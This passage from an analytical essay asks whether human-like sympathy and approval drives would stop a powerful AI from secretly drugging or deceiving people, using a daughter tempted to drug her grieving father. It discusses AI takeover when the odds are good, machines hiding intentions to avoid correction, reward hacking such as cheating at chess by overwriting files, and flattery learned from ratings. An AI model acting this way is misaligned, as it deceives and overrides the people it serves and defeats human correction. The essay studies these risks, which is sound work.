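He also denies that ignorance leaves people freer, since they only believe they have more liberty than they do. He compares the programme to hiding Covid-19 vaccines in flu jabs. About 3% of people in the United Kingdom refused the vaccine in the summer of 2021, so secrecy would have gained very little while risking a great deal of trust. A secret that so many people had to keep would also probably come out.

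That last argument is weak against Ruth, who can keep the secret by herself. The vaccine comparison applies to her better than it first appears. If her father would agree to the pill, she can simply ask him. Secrecy changes what he takes only if he would refuse, and then it overrides him. (There are a few exceptions, for instance if the question itself would distress him.)

Crutchfield's argument shows that someone can think carefully about a safe and effective tool and conclude that the objections to secrecy are outweighed, but it doesn't show what he or anyone else would do with the drug. His argument depends on the possible end of humanity, and he recognises that readers who can't accept the conclusion may prefer to give up on compulsion. A father's low spirits are a much weaker reason, but Ruth would have to deceive only one man rather than a whole population.

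### Persuasion instead of a pill

Until recently, a long deception took a lot of work. To forge letters from her father's estranged brother, Ruth would have had to imitate the brother's style, remember what she had written and think of answers to her father's questions. A chatbot could now do much of this for her.

Chatbots can also be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who had each spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000, moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters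 did. In the last experiment, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

The amount the AI systems wrote seems to explain much of their advantage over the debaters. In the first experiment, their replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. In a later experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to roughly human length and speed, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that had beaten them.

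This may not help Ruth much with her father's grief. He isn't mistaken about a policy, and reading facts, even three hundred words of them every few seconds, probably wouldn't make him miss his wife less. The participants were also talking to strangers, whereas Ruth has known her father all her life. But the experiments do show that someone with no skill at persuasion can now get highly skilled help. That could matter if she wanted to talk him into something, such as taking the pill or moving into a home. He could still refuse, which he couldn't do if she put a drug in his coffee without telling him.

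Suppose instead that Ruth sets up a chatbot to imitate her father's brother. If her father knows it is a chatbot, nobody has deceived him. If he doesn't, the messages are like the forged letters, except that the chatbot could answer him at any hour for years, so the effort of keeping up the lie would no longer force her to stop. She would still risk discovery, since the real brother might telephone. The deception could also prevent a real reconciliation, because her father would have no reason to write to his brother if he believed they had already made up.

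Carers could use the same tool to extend a lie they already tell a woman with dementia. Staff who now say that her dead husband is at the cottage could let her speak to an imitation of him. She might find that more comforting than a nurse's excuse, and she would be less likely to discover the lie. It is hard to say whether this would be worse than the excuse. A nurse who thinks a quick white lie is acceptable might feel differently about staging a conversation with her husband every afternoon.

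### Values that only seem to agree

Ruth's and Clare's values look the same until someone offers them the pill. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether human values in general agree only until people get such options. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, meaning that a very powerful agent with slightly wrong goals would create a future worth almost nothing. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a future in which nobody cares about contact with reality and everyone lives in an experience machine. Carlsmith says some of his friends would endorse that. He asks why it would be safe to give other humans that much power if small differences in values are so dangerous.

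He quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who thinks moral systems agree about everyday cases because people developed them to fit those cases. For example, utilitarians and religious believers both favor giving to charity and oppose stealing from the poor. Their principles diverge when taken to extremes, where Alexander's utilitarian would fill the universe with rats on heroin. Putting the pill in the coffee is a small move away from everyday cases and toward those extremes.

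Carlsmith thinks that very many people would make a decent future, and he is wary of judging anyone by what they would do as dictator of the universe. But he argues that people can live together now partly because they don't have to find out what each would do with that much power. That depends heavily on laws, incentives and limits on each person's power, and to some extent on shared values. This is close to the capability explanation, applied to a whole society.

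A reader objected to the worry that adding powerful agents with different values would make our own situation worse. The reader argued that ordinary population growth would then do the same, but doubted that a person would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion. This is a fair reply about large numbers of strangers who each have a little power, but it is less reassuring when one person depends heavily on another, such as a frail man whose daughter buys his food, keeps his keys and makes his coffee.

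Two people on an internet forum had a similar argument about generations. One said that we don't know what the next generation will choose to do, but are generally happy to leave the future to them. The other was happy to do so only while the next generation lacked the technology to do something irreversible, such as locking in their own values. This person argued that, up to now, each generation could repair the mistakes of the one before.

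The same person thought it quite plausible that people would want to wirehead themselves after enough reflection. Their reasons for waiting were that we might still discover a good objection, and that we could do it better and for longer if we first became richer and safer. Both reasons might eventually disappear. The first participant disagreed, and said that almost anyone would think a future without friendship and compassion was bad. If the second participant is right, even a value as widespread as the dislike of false happiness could be temporary, and it would be a mistake to do anything permanent based on what people want now.

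The father already trusted his daughters when he gave them both keys without knowing everything they might do with them. He could always shout at them or change the locks. If the effect of Ruth's pill wears off, he can still do either when he finds out, but a permanent effect might leave him not minding.

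## What does the answer mean for machines built with human-like social drives?

Suppose a machine looks after the widower instead of Ruth and Clare. It has the same drives as his daughters, so it likes him to be happy and to think well of it. But it is clever enough to invent the perfect pill, give it to him unnoticed, and stop anyone from keeping it out of his house or switching it off.

The two explanations of human restraint lead to opposite predictions about a machine built with human-like social drives. If a man's daughters don't drug him only because the available drugs are poor and they might be caught, the machine, which faces neither obstacle, will drug him. If their values hold them back, engineers might be able to copy those values into the machine, and it would not drug him.

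In the formula, a very capable machine has a *q* close to 1, and *c* and *p* close to 0, so it acts whenever *aH* − *bD* is greater than *r*. With the earlier numbers (*H* = 10, *D* = 4 and no reluctance to override him), a machine that weighed harm as Ruth does would get 6 and act, while one that weighed it as Clare does would get −2 and refrain. But a machine that can make the pill undetectable can probably make it nearly harmless too. If *D* falls to 1, the machine that weighs harm as Clare does gets 7 and also drugs him, unless *r* is at least 7. Giving a machine Clare's concern about harm may therefore protect him only until the machine finds a less harmful drug.

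### The share price

A reader of Turner's essay on reward gave an example of how more power alone could change what a machine does. An AI runs a company and gets its reward from the share price. While it is weak, it can raise the price only by making the company more valuable, so it does that. Once it is powerful, it takes over the ticker that displays the price. The reader argued that the AI's goal hasn't changed and that it has only become able to raise the displayed price without making the company more valuable.

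Ruth's equivalent of the number is how cheerful her father sounds on the phone. For now, she can improve it only by calling him, visiting him and getting his friends to call.

The reply to the reader repeated Turner's claim that a trained agent doesn't aim at reward. If thoughts about better products kept leading to reward, the AI may have come to care about products, and it would then have no use for a fake number. Whether the reader or the reply is right probably depends on how the AI earned its reward while it was weak. An AI executive that had often raised the share price by talking up the shares would have learned to care about something other than good products.

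David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of training machines by reward, have suggested a use closer to caregiving, in which a user asks a machine to improve his fitness and the machine gets a reward based on his heart rate, sleep and steps. His reported satisfaction could help to correct the reward. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes notes that the machine could earn this reward in ways the user wouldn't like, such as forcing him to exercise on pain of death, attaching his step counter to a paint shaker, or drugging him so that he sleeps longer.

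Programmers can deal with such tricks today by switching the machine off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes (2025) expects this to work well for quite a while, but to fail once a machine can foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by hiding its intentions. Its record up to that point would be as uninformative as thirty years of watching Ruth. The pill is one of the situations in which an agent doesn't gain from cooperating, and Byrnes also rejects the idea that an agent will cooperate in those situations because it gains from cooperating in the other 95%.

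### Keeping the machine cautious

If fear of failure is what restrains people, engineers could try to build more of it into machines. A reader commenting on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* proposed this, citing a report by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley on AIs that dislike risk. Such an AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world.

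Suppose the machine values the payment at 0.9, control of everything at 1 and a failed takeover at 0. A takeover with an 80% chance of success is worth 0.8, so the machine takes the payment, but one with a 99% chance is worth 0.99, so it rebels. Engineers could make the machine need better odds before rebelling by making the payment worth nearly as much as control, but they would have to remain the ones who could provide it. Byrnes answered that a machine able to act in the world without human checks could set up its own income and take what it wants "risk-free". The reader replied that a machine built to this plan would value the payment just as much however rich it became, and that working without human checks wouldn't necessarily make a takeover risk-free.

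Byrnes also says that risk aversion is very different from niceness. A callous machine that fears getting caught will wait until it has a good plan. The nursing homes that added schizophrenia diagnoses to residents' records were showing this kind of caution.

### Forced bliss

Byrnes's main argument in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* concerns a hypothetical machine that learns much as a human brain does. If engineers gave it only Sympathy Reward, he argues, this would lead it to the heroin drips described earlier, or it might kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes doesn't consider this the worst possible future, but he thinks the vast majority of people would prefer one in which anybody who wants a normal life can go on living it.

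Human carers seem to want calm much more than bliss for the people they look after, so perhaps engineers could build that preference into machines. A machine that cared only about ending distress would have no reason to drug a contented man, but it would still have a reason to sedate a grieving widower or anyone else who was crying.

Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to push the other way. A machine that found people's good opinion rewarding might come to take pride in respecting their preferences and following their norms, and forced bliss would offend against both. (Whether such pride would outlast any chance of getting caught is the dispute between his pessimist and his optimist in an earlier section.)

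### The slow way round

Even if the pride lasts, the wish for bliss might still win gradually. When AI researchers forbid a machine one method, it may find the closest method they didn't forbid, which they call the "nearest unblocked strategy". Byrnes's pessimist imagines a machine that wants hedonium and also wants to follow society's norms. It never breaks a norm, but it nudges the norms towards hedonium, perhaps without intending to, until forcing bliss on people is normal.

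The widower's neighbours might first accept the pill for the recently bereaved, then for anyone lonely, and twenty years later ask why a daughter would let her father go without it. The machine would at no point have done anything that most people around it thought wrong.

The reader who invented the share-price example offers contraception as a human parallel. People once had a bundle of values that included both sex and children, and contraception let them have the sex without the children. Most people today think this kept what mattered, but people surveyed before contraception would have given very mixed answers. The reader suspects that we look back at whatever we happened to keep and call it our true values. The reply was that this wasn't wireheading, because both desires had grown out of past rewards of different kinds. Either way, people's approval after a gradual change can't show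 that people at the start would have wanted it.

Byrnes's optimist replies that the machine's pride needn't be short-sighted. If it cares about respecting people, it should notice that its own behaviour is shifting their judgement year after year, and object. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single very powerful machine could plan ahead. It might also see treating people decently now and helping them towards a good future as parts of the same life story. The pessimist points out that these aims will sometimes conflict, and that nothing guarantees the machine will then give the future enough weight. The optimist concedes this and claims only that the plan might work.

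The optimist also says that normal people wouldn't put others into experience machines against their will. The pessimist agrees about the short term but not the long term. Human behaviour is limited evidence for either view, because nobody has ever had an experience machine. The spectators who wouldn't take away a stranger's choice of bonus give the optimist some support. So does the history of opium syrup, which spread through whole streets but later fell out of favour, showing that norms can shift back. But parents had the warning of dead and comatose children, which they wouldn't have with a harmless pill.

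### How much sympathy is enough?

The optimist in Byrnes (2026) makes one stronger argument. A machine with strong enough sympathy will force bliss on everyone, while extremely weak sympathy will have no effect, so some strength in between should be useful without overriding the machine's other motives. The pessimist says this argument isn't conclusive, and the optimist admits that the right strength is an open question.

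A small calculation suggests why pride may not always stop the machine from forcing bliss on the father. Let *s* be the strength of the machine's sympathy. Suppose an ordinary kindness, such as making his tea, adds 1 to the father's happiness and takes 0.1 in effort, so the machine helps him only if *s* is above 0.1. Suppose also that forced bliss adds 10 and the machine's pride counts 6 against it, so the machine refrains only if *s* is below 0.6. Any *s* between 0.1 and 0.6 then makes the machine both safe and useful. But if it invents a drug that adds 100, and pride still counts only 6 against using it, the machine refrains only if *s* is below 0.06. That is too low for it to make his tea, so no value of *s* makes it both safe and useful.

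The calculation assumes that pride has a fixed weight that a large enough benefit can outweigh. A machine for which drugging people was unthinkable, in Frankfurt's sense, would not do it however large the benefit. Byrnes concludes that he was wrong to think the slow route made the approach hopeless in principle, but he still thinks that route could make it fail in practice.

### Chatbots that want a good rating

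Unlike the machine Byrnes has in mind, today's chatbots learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote, and companies then adjust them, partly using people's ratings of their answers. Byrnes (2025) thinks that when such a chatbot acts kindly, we can be reasonably confident it isn't hiding callous indifference, because it learned its habits from human writing. If so, engineers have already copied some human kindness by imitation, without anything like Sympathy Reward.

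Ratings are a kind of approval, and they reward flattery over honesty whenever the rater prefers to be flattered. If the widower rated his chatbot every evening, it might learn to tell him that his friends had treated him badly, which would be pleasant to hear and might keep him at home. Byrnes (2026) expects that a machine would flatter people if it wanted their immediate approval, and brainwash them if it wanted their eventual approval. Even a machine that prided itself on being helpful would tend to flatter, because people don't usually think it kind to keep pressing a point they have asked to drop.

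Companies also train models on results, such as whether a program passes its tests. Byrnes reported in 2025 that this training had led to a small but growing amount of callous behaviour. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had seen reward hacking in recent training runs, in which a model earns its reward without doing the job properly. The journalist Sasha Rogelberg mentions a study from March 2025 in which AI systems cheated at chess by overwriting the game's files or getting moves from a chess program.

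These systems cheated on their scores, which is a small-scale version of taking over the ticker in the share-price example. That example suggests that such cheating will become more common as models improve, but *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated* leaves open whether it will. Because the cheating didn't involve people, it also tells us more about machines that work for a number than about machines that like someone.

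Byrnes would rather build what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", a machine that takes pride in being right and honest and shares its ideas with people instead of acting on them. It would tell the father that his brother hadn't written. People might ignore its advice, or it might be able to convince them of anything, so a mistake in building it could still be fatal. Byrnes expects the plan to fail but prefers it because the others he can think of seem worse.

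### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants AI to have maternal instincts toward people, a stronger bond than sympathy. He made this proposal at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, according to Rogelberg (2025) in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*. Hinton argued that the only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He doesn't believe people can keep AI submissive, because much smarter systems would find all sorts of ways around that, as Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI*. In this report's terms, he expects that limiting AI's means and threatening punishment will stop working, so he relies on its values.

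A baby controls its mother largely by crying. Hinton told Zhao (2025) in an interview that evolution wired mothers to protect their babies, and that a mother can't tolerate the sound of her baby crying. Many of the mothers who bought Godfrey's Cordial couldn't tolerate the crying either, or couldn't afford to let it go on. The opium in the cordial stopped the crying, which took away the baby's main means of control. Something besides an instinct to respond to distress has to make a mother find out what is wrong.

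Hinton's remedy, AI mothers, is also uncomfortably close to the danger he describes. He has suggested that a superintelligent AI could control people as an adult controls a three-year-old, with the digital equivalent of sweets (TechCentral.ie, 2026). An AI mother could do the same. He prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother", but being unable to remove an AI is reassuring only if it treats people well.

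Hinton has since described more fully what the machine should want. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* quotes a slide from his talk in Toronto, which says the AI should want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential." The second half of this aim resembles concern for people's real good, because someone kept happy with drugs isn't realising any potential. But the machine would have to decide what our potential was, and the slide already describes it as limited.

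The proposal also puts all of humanity in the group that carers have been most willing to drug and deceive. A machine that saw us as babies might care a lot about not harming us but very little about overriding our wishes. It would then act like the copy of Clare with a low *r*, who uses the pill as soon as it is nearly harmless.

Hinton thinks most AI mothers wouldn't want to remove their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. That is plausible, and Turner makes a similar argument about people who refuse to wirehead themselves. But an AI mother could keep her own instinct and still alter the humans she cares for.

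Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the proposal a simplified version of something he had advocated for years. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* describes his plan for machines that can act only to achieve set goals, within built-in guardrails. The guardrails would include empathy, subservience to humans and simple rules such as "Don't run people over". Unlike maternal instincts, subservience would require the machine to stop when the father told it to. But he would first need to know about the pill, and Hinton doubts that a much smarter machine would stay subservient.

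LeCun also points out that people's parental instincts extend to helpless creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. This is encouraging, since a machine would have to care about a species other than its own. But people can care for an animal without considering its preferences, as most cat lovers do when they have a vet neuter their cat.

In October 2026 Hinton was still using the mother-and-child comparison. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) noted that researchers had no reliable way to make a superintelligent system put people's safety first. Byrnes doubts that love needs a separate solution. He thinks the engineering principles behind companionate love in the brain are not interestingly different from those behind Sympathy and Approval Reward. If maternal love is similar, Hinton's proposal has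 the same problem of how strong to make each drive.

### Where the comparison with people fails

Adults usually deal with others of roughly equal power. The widower, for example, can shout at his daughters, and they have to live with what he thinks of them. Babies and people with advanced dementia are a better guide to how a very powerful machine might treat us, and people's record of treating them well is mixed. The comparison is limited, because the machine would be further beyond everyone than any mother is beyond her baby. A mother also has neighbours who can see how she treats her baby, and she was once a baby herself, while the machine would have no such observers and would never have been one of us.

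Byrnes warns that human social drives have always developed in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed. Clare can guess what her father's grief is like partly because she has the same kind of brain and has lost her mother. Engineers could try to give a machine emotions of its own, or they could let it watch a great deal of video, then find and label the concepts of human emotions it had formed. Byrnes leans towards labelling. A machine built that way might accurately recognise grief as a bad feeling and still not grasp why a widower wouldn't want to be rid of it.

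The machine would also have to identify whose welfare matters. People's sympathy seems to start from faces, voices and touch, and it doesn't extend to bacteria. Byrnes worries that a machine might care as little about us as we do about bacteria, or that it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. The second mistake resembles Yudkowsky's microscopic mannequins, except that this machine would be sincerely fond of the teddy bears.

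Children depend on other people for years. Byrnes suggests that everyone learns from experience how good it is to have compassionate people around, and that this helps make people proud of being compassionate themselves. A machine that had never needed looking after might not learn this. Some differences between machines and people favour the engineers. They can leave out spite, although Byrnes suspects that a machine without it might be worse at understanding people who feel it. Unlike parents of teenagers, engineers can also choose whose approval the machine cares about.

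A machine may not need to resemble us to be safe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that its motives only have to produce safe behaviour whenever it actually has a dangerous option. On this view, engineers could build in a refusal to drug people without working out why Clare refuses. But the essay concedes that this doesn't resolve every worry about a machine that also has long-term goals, such as the worry that it will find the nearest unblocked strategy.

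Engineers could also stop a machine's values from changing. Clare can't help learning from her father's humming once she has used the pill, but engineers could stop a machine from learning from such signs before it tried anything similar. Byrnes sees a dilemma. If the machine keeps learning from signs of happiness, it will eventually meet new technologies that produce the signs without the good. If it stops, what it has learned will gradually lose its meaning as the world and its own understanding change. He would mostly let it go on learning, as people do, and hope it had the foresight to protect what it already cared about.
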